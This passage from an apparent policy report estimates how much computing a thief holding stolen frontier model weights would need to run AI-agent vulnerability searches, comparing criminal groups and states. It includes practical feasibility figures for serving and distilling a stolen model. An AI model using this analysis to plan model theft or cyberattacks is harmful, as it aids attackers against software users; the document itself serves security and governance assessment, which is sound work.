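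### From dollars to node-hours

A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and a node-hour is one eight-chip server doing the same. Dividing a bill by the rent gives the hardware that the money would have hired:

**node-hours = dollars ÷ (8 × rent per GPU-hour)**

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 node-hours with eight GPUs per node. One node would take about six weeks to run the search, and six nodes would take about one week.

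A rent of $2.50 an hour is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 and the newer B200 at $9.52.

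Prices also differ a great deal between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for a whole prepaid node, or $5.97 per chip. The choice of rent changes the answer several times over:

| Chip and price | Rent per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $20,000 | Time on one node |
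|---|---|---|---|
| H100, cheapest listing | $1.49 | 13,400 | 70 days |
| H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | 8,500 | 44 days |
| H100, November index | $2.95 | 6,800 | 35 days |
| H100, Amazon | $5.97 | 3,350 | 17 days |
| B200, November index | $9.52 | 2,100 | 11 days |

The bill is fixed in dollars, so assuming a lower rent converts it into more chip-hours, even though the search itself needs no more computing. A low rent therefore gives a more cautious estimate of the hardware needed. The B200 row shows a shorter time mainly because a B200 does more work in an hour, and the H100 rows apply to a thief who has only H100s.

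A thief who already owns the server pays much less than the rent. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so running it for six weeks uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1,000. A thief without a server may not be able to rent one at any listed price, since SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip in early 2026.

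### Why six weeks is normally too long

The conversion assumes that the whole $20,000 paid for chip time. List prices normally include a margin above the cost of running the model, so the search probably used less chip time than the conversion suggests.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives some idea of how much less. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. That spending is 55 cents per dollar of revenue and presumably includes training and research as well as serving customers. If the OpenBSD search was priced like Anthropic's average sale, computing accounted for at most $11,000 of its cost, and the six weeks drop to 23 days.

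The share spent on computing could be far smaller. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites an 85% margin from the same filing. That margin probably subtracts only the cost of running models for customers, because a company that spends 55% of its revenue on compute can't have an 85% margin overall. On that reading, $3,000 of the $20,000 went to computing, enough for 150 node-hours, or about six days on one node.

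*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during 2026, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents rose. Phillips thinks the industry's prices are below its costs. If a developer sold tokens for less than the computing cost, the dollar conversion would give too few hours instead of too many. But falling token prices and rising chip rents show only that margins are shrinking, not how large they were at the start, and Anthropic's filing suggests that its margins were large.

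Developers may also pay less than the market rent for chips, by signing long contracts or owning the chips. Each dollar they spend then covers more chip time than the formula assumes, so six weeks is an upper bound in normal conditions but not a guaranteed one.

### A check against two exploits

The two Linux exploits that Anthropic described in detail have both a price and a duration, so they provide a test of the conversion. One cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. At $20 per node-hour, $2,000 would buy 100 node-hours, but one node can supply only 24 in a day. The other cost under $1,000 and took half a day, which converts to 50 node-hours, compared with the 12 that one node could have supplied. In both cases, the bill converts to about four times as many node-hours as a single node could have supplied in the time.

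It is more likely that the price overstates the hardware than that Anthropic used four or more nodes for the agent. A frontier model may well be spread over that many nodes, but a developer would be unlikely to reserve them all for one agent, and the agent's share of a busy cluster would be small.

A single copy could not easily have run up the $2,000 bill either. Writing 50 tokens a second without a break, it would produce 4.3 million tokens in a day, which would cost about $110 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.7. The rest must have come from reading, a higher price per token, or several copies working at once. None of these would have required four nodes, because one node can run several copies at the same time.

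### From tokens to node-hours

The other conversion leaves prices out. A server reads and writes at different speeds, so each needs its own term:

**node-hours = (tokens read afresh ÷ reading speed + tokens written ÷ writing speed) ÷ 3,600**

Both speeds are in tokens per second for one node, and cached text hardly counts as reading.

Leading US developers don't publish such speeds, but good figures exist for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, whose weights are public. Each model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek's model on 12 nodes with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, each node processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

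DeepSeek's own service was similar. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours in February 2025, when the service read 608 billion tokens, 56% of them from its cache, and wrote 168 billion. It reports speeds of 73,700 tokens a second for reading, including cached text, and 14,800 for writing. The overview attributes these speeds to each H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, but Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) attributes them to each H800 node. They must be per node, because at those speeds the day's reading would occupy 95 nodes and the writing 131, and their sum matches the 227 nodes that DeepSeek used on average.

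To apply the formula to the OpenBSD search, suppose it used 5 billion tokens, the number its cost would have bought at the price Tenable paid for the same model. Suppose also that 94% of the tokens were cached, 5% were new input and 1% were output, roughly as in the itemised bill of the 58-worker project. At LMSYS' speeds, a node would read the 250 million new tokens in 80 minutes and write the 50 million output tokens in 37 minutes. The whole search would take about two node-hours, compared with 27 without any caching.

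Two node-hours is 500 times less than the 1,000 node-hours estimated from the dollar cost. The margin explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from unrealistic assumptions about speed. Anthropic's model is probably larger than DeepSeek's, and both sets of speeds come from servers handling short conversations, while an agent's history may be twenty or a hundred times as long. Standard benchmarks have the same limitation. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* both report tests in which the model reads 8,000 tokens, writes 1,000 and stops.

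### One server, many runs

A node reaches those speeds only when it works on many runs together. Fetching the weights takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for a single token, but if seventy runs are each waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every run that needs it. This is called batching, and it lets one node serve many users at once.

In DeepSeek's figures, each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second and a writing node produced 14,800 tokens a second, so about 700 conversations shared the node. A lone conversation on the same node would run faster, but far less than 700 times faster. With ordinary software it might get 30 tokens a second, leaving more than 99% of the node's writing capacity unused.

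The thousand OpenBSD runs would each have written about 50,000 tokens under the assumptions above. The following comparison is for a model of DeepSeek's size and ignores reading and time spent waiting for tools:

| Runs at once | Speed of each run | Time to write 50 million tokens | Rent at $20 per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tokens a second | 19 days | $9,300 |
| 70 | 20 tokens a second | 10 hours | $200 |

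A thief who runs one attempt at a time waits 46 times as long and pays 46 times as much for the same tokens as one who runs many in parallel. Until the server is full, extra parallel attempts add little to the bill. This matters a great deal for vulnerability research because most runs fail, and the failed runs mostly use capacity that a single run would have left idle.

A node that serves fewer runs can give each of them more tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis notes that the cost per token falls when users accept slower replies. Some customers still prefer speed. An August 2026 article in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes "fast modes" that developers sell at premium prices, and software that speeds up a single run on ordinary Nvidia chips. A thief with a deadline could also choose speed, but making each run faster would help little in a search of a thousand files.

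Batching works less well on a small system when the model is a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek's is. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 to choose from in most layers and uses eight for each token. If seventy runs each need one token, an average expert processes only about two tokens, so the chip fetches most of the experts but does very little computation with each.

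Large services avoid this problem by spreading the experts over many chips and sending each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that with large enough batches, this makes the experts as efficient as layers that every token passes through. But it requires many chips and thousands of simultaneous runs, which a thief with one or two nodes doesn't have.

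### How long histories fill the memory

The number of runs that fit on a node depends mainly on the length of their histories, because each run's keys and values have to be in chip memory while the model generates text.

Memory per token depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes at two bytes per number. This is unusually little because DeepSeek compresses the keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B, a public model from Meta with a more conventional design, stores about 516 kilobytes per token.

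Eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, hold 1,128 gigabytes between them. DeepSeek's weights take up about 670. After some working space, perhaps 400 gigabytes remain for histories. The table shows how many runs fit in that space, for DeepSeek's design and for one that stores as much per token as Llama does:

| Average history per run | DeepSeek's design | Llama's design |
|---|---|---|
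| 5,000 tokens (a chat) | 1,140 | 155 |
| 80,000 tokens (an agent with compaction) | 71 | 9 |
| 400,000 tokens (an agent without compaction) | 14 | 1 |

So a server that could hold over a thousand chats has room for 71 agents, or 14 if their scaffold never shortens the history. Memory also limited the earlier comparison to 70 runs. At 20 tokens a second each, those 70 runs generate 1,400 tokens a second in total, about a tenth of the speed of a node in DeepSeek's service.

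Long histories also slow the writing of new tokens, because the chip has to read a run's stored keys and values for each one. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that DeepSeek's form of attention, the part of the model that uses the keys and values, does over a hundred times as much arithmetic per number fetched as the standard form, which makes it much less dependent on memory speed. A stolen model might have a similar advantage, depending on its developer, but the leading US companies keep such details secret.

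An agent that is waiting for a tool doesn't need its history on the chip. DeepSeek keeps its cache on disk and loads it when a conversation resumes, and a thief could do the same. A node could then have a few hundred agents in progress if most were compiling or testing something at any given moment.

With these limits included, the token route gives a more believable estimate for OpenBSD. Running 70 at a time, the agents take 10 hours to write 50 million tokens, and the node takes a little over an hour to read the new input, for a total of about 11 node-hours. If the stolen model needs five times as much hardware per token as DeepSeek's, which is a guess, the total rises to about 56 node-hours. If the agents also wrote 5% of the tokens instead of 1%, it rises to about 250. The dollar route gave 150 to 550 node-hours after removing the margin, so the two estimates now overlap. The search probably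 needed a few days to a few weeks of one node's time.

### What makes a thief less efficient

All of the dollar figures depend on the thief getting as much output from a chip as the developer does. Several things make that difficult, starting with the size of the model.

DeepSeek's 670 gigabytes of weights exceed the 640 gigabytes of memory in a node of eight H100s. A two-terabyte model, in line with RAND's description of frontier models, would need four H100 nodes or two H200 nodes just to hold its weights. The ten V100s in Puri's study have at most 320 gigabytes in total. A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

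Splitting a model over several nodes slows it down because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that links between nodes are much slower than those inside one. Developers buy fast networks to connect their nodes, but a thief with a few second-hand servers may have only ordinary cables. However, if four nodes ran without any loss of speed, they would finish the 1,000 node-hours of work in ten days, compared with six weeks for one node.

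Older chips have less and slower memory, so they hold fewer runs at once and generate tokens more slowly. The six-week figure already accounts for using H100s, because it is based on their rental price. A thief with chips from before 2022 would need longer. Rental prices roughly indicate how much a chip's generation matters. In late November, customers paid over three times as much for an hour on a B200 as on an H100, though scarcity probably explains some of the difference.

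Running the model also requires serving software, which divides the model between chips, forms the batches and manages the cache. Anyone can download good programs for this, such as SGLang and vLLM. SemiAnalysis found that both supported DeepSeek's V4 Pro at release, and that most of the advertised settings worked without major problems. But developers who release a model publicly want others to run it. Nobody would have prepared these programs for a stolen model with an unpublished design, so the thief would have to adapt one of them.

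Getting the software to run is also easier than getting it to run fast. In May 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its speeds and methods, LMSYS came close to those speeds with an open-source system, which it believed was the first to do so. vLLM's developers later raised the speed of DeepSeek's model from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens a second per H200 through software changes alone. Someone with the earlier version would have needed almost 50% more chips for the same work. A thief's first attempt could easily be slower than that earlier version, unless the thief had also stolen the developer's serving code.

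Finally, a thief may have too little work to fill the machines. A developer has customers around the clock, though demand still varies. DeepSeek's service needed 278 nodes at its busiest and 227 on average. Someone who wants one exploit from one long run will leave nearly all of a node idle. A search over hundreds of files can keep the node busy because there is always another file to start on.

### A tenfold loss

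Moderate losses in hardware and software efficiency can multiply into a large one. In an invented example with no extreme numbers, a thief's chips are half as fast as H100s, the thief's software gets half the performance from them that the developer's would, and small batches waste 60% of what is left. The thief then needs ten times as many node-hours.

At a tenfold loss, the $20,000 search takes 10,000 node-hours. One node would need 417 days, and ten nodes would need the original six weeks. Renting the nodes would cost $200,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, while electricity for owned servers would cost about $10,000.

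That applies the penalty to an upper bound. The developer's margin works in the other direction:

| Share of the price that paid for computing | One node, developer's efficiency | One node, tenfold loss | Ten nodes, tenfold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 days | 14 months | 42 days |
| 55% | 23 days | 7.5 months | 23 days |
| 15% | 6 days | 9 weeks | 6 days |

If Anthropic's margin on running its models is 85%, it offsets most of a tenfold loss of efficiency, and a thief who ran the model that inefficiently on one node would take nine weeks instead of six. In the worst case in the table, the search becomes impractical on one node but remains feasible on ten. The loss would then cost a thief with spare servers some money, but it would delay a thief with only one server by more than a year, by which time somebody else may have found and fixed the flaw.

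## Whether the cost of a given task is rising or falling

The $20,000 search of OpenBSD used a model from April 2026. A later model might do the same search for much less, but the newest models are also used for longer jobs that cost more than any previous agent work. People who disagree about whether agents are getting cheaper often do so because some are looking at the cost of a fixed task and others at the cost of the longest jobs agents can do.

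### Ord's hourly cost

METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising. The resulting time horizons measure what a model can do but largely exclude what it costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether costs were growing faster than the horizons. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they would stay as competitive with human workers as before. If costs grew faster than task length, the best agents would become less and less practical.

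Ord defines a model's hourly cost in terms of its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time:

**hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ the time horizon**

A model with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on such a task costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

The data came from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew with the money allowed per task. Every model's curve eventually flattened. Ord marked the "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The hourly cost was far higher near a model's limit:

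| Model | Hourly cost on easier terms | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the plateau) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| OpenAI's o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on the same chart. GPT-5's cost works out to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.

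These increases happen within a single model as its budget grows, so they do not show that agents cost more each year. They are another case of the diminishing returns that AISI measured on cyber tasks. To look for a trend across models, Ord compared their hourly costs and found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. The correlation at the sweet spot was weak, the chart had few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the price of the older o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. He called the result "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

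### The reply from individual runs

In 2026 a critic answered Ord using METR's data on individual runs. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close to its 50% horizon and divided the price of the tokens by what a human would have charged for the same task. The median ratio was about 3% for the latest models, or $3.60 an hour if the human charges $120. This ratio had not risen as the models' horizons grew from minutes to hours.

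The critic then counted a success only if the run cost less than a set fraction of what the human would cost. Even with a limit of 1/32, the length of the longest task that a model could do at least half the time kept doubling about every three months. Tighter limits somewhat shortened the tasks each model could do, but they hardly slowed the growth.

The two calculations differ so much because Ord's uses the most that a run was allowed to spend, while the critic's uses what the runs actually spent. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but its estimated horizon reached that range only when the limit was above $10 per task. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of all lengths, so a few successes on tasks of four hours or more can raise it. A low limit cuts off those expensive runs and shortens the estimated horizon, even if it is high enough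 for every task of one to two hours. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. The critic estimated that this overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

The 3% figure is a median over successful runs, but someone running a campaign pays the average cost, including failures. If half the runs fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the 3% becomes 6%. Including failures made little difference for most models, but it raised the ratio for o1 and o3. The critic also priced tokens as if half were input and half output. This was close enough for the few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded, but it could be far off for others.

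The reply has better evidence on whether hourly costs have risen from model to model, because it uses more models and the amount spent on each run. Ord's curves are still useful for showing how much an operator must be willing to spend to get everything a model can do. A thief searching many programs can set a low spending limit and give up on the expensive ones, but a thief who has to break into one particular system may need a task near the limit of the model's ability, where further gains are very expensive.

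METR (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. To estimate the cost of human labour, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. An attacker with skilled staff and few chips could also switch from agents to people at such a point.

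### A constant ratio still means a growing bill

For a thief who is short of chips, the amount of computing a task takes matters more than how its price compares with human wages. That amount can grow quickly even if agents still cost 3% as much as humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's 50% horizon has doubled every four to seven months. If the ratio of agent to human cost stayed constant, the price of a task at the horizon would double just as often, growing by a factor of 3.3 to 8 per year.

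That is the price of the hardest task a model can do half the time, and that task changes each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both this kind of price and the price of a fixed level of performance, using benchmark scores and archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. The price of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

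The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls to a tenth, but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the previous one did, although reaching the old score now costs only a tenth as much as before.

The price of reaching a given score fell fastest for high scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest. An attack that has only just become possible may therefore get cheaper faster than average.

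### The price of the same task

The evidence for falling prices is strongest for short questions in science and mathematics. For software engineering, the closest of the three areas to vulnerability research, Gundlach and colleagues based their main estimate on only 13 data points. They estimate that prices fell by a factor of 4.7 per year, with a 90% range from a 32-fold fall to an increase of nearly 50%.

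Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's work on the cost of inference, gives an example of falling cost in advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

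Hacking tests suggest a similar fall, though few of them include prices. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's Zero Energy network every time, but the older model's median run cost about 2.6 times as much. On the known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 needed about 90 times as many runs per working exploit as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's exploits were cheaper unless each of its runs cost at least 90 times as much.

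Most of the fall in the Firefox example comes from better reliability, which also accounts for much of the progress McFadyen and colleagues measured. In their tests, newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, with the largest reduction on cyber tasks. Output tokens make up only part of the cost, but a model that writes less usually rereads less too.

These figures are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. For those tasks, an operator can keep using the old model until the developer withdraws it, and someone who has stolen the model can keep using it indefinitely.

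A fixed task also has no price until some model can do it. METR (2026) points out that a new model can reach scores that an earlier one could hardly have reached at any cost. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in with the budget it was given. Tasks usually seem to go from impossible to expensive, and then quickly get cheaper. Epoch AI illustrates the last stage with a software job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If prices fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

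Nobody knows very precisely how fast the cost of a given task is changing. Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, the work a unit of inference compute can do on tasks AI already performs, from the range of tasks AI can perform at all. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by about a factor of ten. They also come from tests that developers can optimise for, and small, cheap models tend to do better on such tests than in real work.

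Some estimates measure training compute instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and compares their scores with their training compute. The training compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold per year, with estimates ranging from no fall to 50-fold. By a rule of thumb that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a sixfold saving in training makes the model about 2.4 times smaller and each token only about 2.4 times cheaper to produce.

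### What a stolen model gains

A stolen model does not improve when its developer releases a better one. Its holder therefore gets only part of the fall in prices, and how much depends on where the savings come from. Gundlach and colleagues separate three causes. They take the improvement in chips from earlier work. They attribute the difference between all models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mainly to competition, because providers of open-weight models have less room for a profit margin. The rest, about three times per year, is technical progress of other kinds:

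| Cause of falling prices | Approximate effect per year | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the money | 1.4 to 1.5 times | Nothing without new chips |
| Smaller profit margins | 1.2 to 2.5 times | Nothing, because a thief pays no margin |
| Better models and serving software | 3 times | The serving software only |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% per year since 2023. Export controls aim to keep this improvement from some buyers.

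Better serving software can speed up a model without changing it. vLLM's developers, for example, raised the speed of DeepSeek's model by almost half. Agents can gain more from such software because they reread so much text. SemiAnalysis describes software that sends each conversation to the server that already holds its history, and moves histories from the chips' scarce memory to cheaper storage. The first technique doesn't help someone with only one server, but the second would let that server handle more runs.

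Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a rough idea of the size of these gains. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain probably came from chips with more or faster memory, so 1.8 probably overstates the gain from software alone.

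Suppose a thief's server needs six weeks for a search. After a year of software improvements at that rate, the same model would finish the search in 24 days. A new model of equal ability, with all of that year's technical progress, would take two weeks on the same chips. The thief, whose model is frozen, would fall behind by a factor of 1.7 after one year and about 3 after two.

### Better scaffolds and smaller copies

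A thief can also change the scaffold. In Lu and Chen's tests, that alone changed the cost per success more than tenfold, which is more than prices typically fall in a year. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The extra submissions use more tokens, though, and need a verifier. Scaffolds can also only be improved so far, so a thief who starts with a good one has little left to gain.

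Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can also lower the cost of a task. Epoch AI says it is one of the main reasons that prices fall for everyone. Someone who has stolen the larger model's weights can do it without the developer noticing, and it takes little computing. A node that runs 70 agents at once and writes 1,400 tokens a second in total would produce a billion tokens in a little over eight days. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens once would take about 16 hours on eight chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second.

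Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models are more brittle, and expects that a model below some size cannot be a strong general agent, however well it is trained. Low-volume uses depend on a few excellent results, so a smaller, weaker copy is a poor substitute on the hardest steps. It could still screen thousands of files and leave the promising ones to the full model.

The thief can also replace the stolen model with a free open-weight model once one can do the same task, and get the savings that were unavailable with the frozen model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. So the cost of a fixed task keeps falling for a thief too, but with a delay. An average across benchmarks may understate that delay for the hardest work, since open-weight models have stalled partway through AISI's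 simulated network attacks.

The slowest searches on poor hardware can take longer than six or seven months. If a thief needed more than a year to repeat the OpenBSD search on one inefficient node, a free model might well catch up with the stolen one before the search finished.

### When defenders search first

Unlike the tasks in a fixed benchmark, the flaws in software change from year to year. Defenders can use the developer's models too, and they fix the flaws they find.

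Suppose a program has ten easy flaws and ten hard ones. A $20 run has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each hard one. An attacker who goes first needs about ten runs, or $200, to find a flaw. If the developers go first, pay for a thousand runs and fix everything they find, they will almost certainly remove all ten easy flaws and probably one of the hard ones. The attacker then needs about 1,100 runs, or $22,000. At $20 per node-hour, the attacker's computing time rises from ten hours on one node to about six and a half weeks, even though the model and the price per run are the same.

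The thief could do worse than in this example, because it treats every run as independent. A thief with Mythos Preview would be searching for flaws that the organisations in Project Glasswing had already missed with the same model, and runs of that model tend to miss the same flaws. The program curl may be an early case, since Mythos Preview found little there after other AI tools had searched the code. AISLE later found flaws in curl, which suggests that a different tool could still find some.

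How far costs rise depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. In May 2026, outside reviewers had not yet checked most of the candidate flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws, some of them easy to find.

A patch can even reduce the computing power an attack needs, because it shows the attacker where the flaw was and leaves only the exploit to develop. This advantage lasts until the victims install the update.

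## Which holders of a stolen model would run short of compute

Whether a thief runs short of compute depends on how many chips they have, how much work they want done, and how soon they need the results. Three researchers who wrote about inference in 2025 reached different conclusions about who would run short, largely because they had different users in mind.

### Three arguments from 2025

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference compute per use grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for all the inference. For anyone running the model on a large scale, inference would be most of the total cost, so stealing the weights would save relatively little.

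Stealing a model saves a larger share of the total cost for someone who plans to use it less. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion (an invented figure). A company that spends $10 billion a year on running the model would save 9% of its first-year costs by stealing it. A thief who plans to spend $20 million running it for one campaign would save 98%. If that campaign needed a hundred times as much inference, running the model would cost $2 billion, and theft would still save a third of the combined cost of training and running it.

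Ord makes an exception for thieves who want excellent results on a few tasks, such as getting information about biological weapons. They may gain from the shift to inference, because more models become good enough when the user can spend heavily on each task. In the February 2025 version of the argument, Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing inference tenfold is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. By that rule, a thief whose model had a tenth of the training compute could make up for it with about 27 times as much inference. A $20,000 search would then cost about $540,000 and occupy 27 nodes for six weeks, which a state could manage but a group with one server could not.

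The rule also has limits. Ord notes that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau that no amount of compute can overcome.

Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, is more confident that high costs limit who can use a powerful model. OpenAI's o3, which had just set records on several tests, cost about $3,000 per task on a set of visual puzzles at its highest setting. If the first very powerful models were that expensive to run, a terrorist group that stole one would struggle to find the money or hardware to make much use of it. A state could run it, but a rival state with more chips and electricity could outcompete the thief. Kidd also notes that a model that relies more on inference can be smaller, which makes its weights easier to steal.

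Kidd's $3,000 turned out to be close to the price of some serious attacks, since Mythos Preview's exploits for known Windows kernel flaws cost about $2,000 each. A criminal group can afford a few thousand dollars, so the price per task is a barrier only if the group needs a great many tasks or a much harder one.

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argues that China can gather enough chips to train a competitive model, but that its chip shortage limits how many companies can do so and how widely they can offer their models. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Running a stolen model for one project takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so Heim's point applies even more strongly to theft.

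In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim gave the example of a company that can serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. The company then earns less and collects less data, which makes it harder to pay for the next model. There is some evidence of this in China. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that the developer Zhipu cut daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous level because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

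### Comparing thieves and campaigns

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a $20,000 search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD takes 8,000 GPU-hours. A thousand such searches in a year take 8 million GPU-hours, or about 900 chips running nonstop. Tenable estimated that continuous scanning could cost up to $500,000 per employee per year. At that rate, a thousand employees would need about 23,000 chips. If each employee used only as much as the average expert in Tenable's trial, they would need about 8,000.

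The table shows how long three thieves would take to do the computing for four campaigns. The criminal group has four nodes of eight H100s, just enough to hold a two-terabyte model. The small state has 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $22 million a year to rent. The major state sets aside 28,000, about 1% of the chips that China probably has or rents. At public token rates, the very hard problem costs the same as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

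| Campaign | Criminal group, 32 chips | Small state, 1,000 chips | Major state, 28,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search ($20,000) | 10 days | 8 hours | As long as the longest run |
| One very hard problem ($6.5 million) | 9 years | 15 weeks | 4 days |
| A thousand searches ($20 million) | 29 years | 11 months | 12 days |
| A year of scanning by a thousand staff ($500 million) | 710 years | 23 years | 10 months |

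These times hold if the whole price goes to computing and the thief runs the model as efficiently as the developer. If only 15% of the price goes to computing and the thief is a tenth as efficient, they are 50% longer.

The criminal group's main obstacle is getting the model to run at all. Four nodes cost about $58,000 a month at $20 per node-hour, whether or not the group uses them fully, and someone has to adapt the serving software to an unpublished design. A group that manages this can finish one search in ten days, or in about three and a half months with a tenfold loss of speed. Kidd's argument therefore holds for groups that can't afford the first few servers and for any group that needs a thousand searches or a breakthrough in mathematics, but not for a group with some money and technical skill that needs only one good flaw.

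Efficiency matters most to the small state. With 1,000 chips and the developer's efficiency, it could search a thousand programs in a year. With a tenfold loss of efficiency, it could search only about 110, which would still be a serious threat if they included the software that its rivals' governments and power companies use. But the state could not also let its own programmers use the stolen model all day, since even a hundred people scanning continuously at Tenable's rate would need about 2,300 chips.

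### How many chips a major state has

A major state can run any of these campaigns, but the fewer chips it has, the more they would interfere with its other work. China is the obvious example, because the United States restricts the chips it can buy.

According to Heim's article, Huawei obtained about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) made by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, through a Chinese intermediary and despite US restrictions. Heim estimates that these would supply as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. The thousand searches would take 0.09% of that, and the thousand scanning staff would take 2.3%.

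Later estimates of the total are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from 2026, adds up the chips from every source. It measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of operations per second with an H100's:

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
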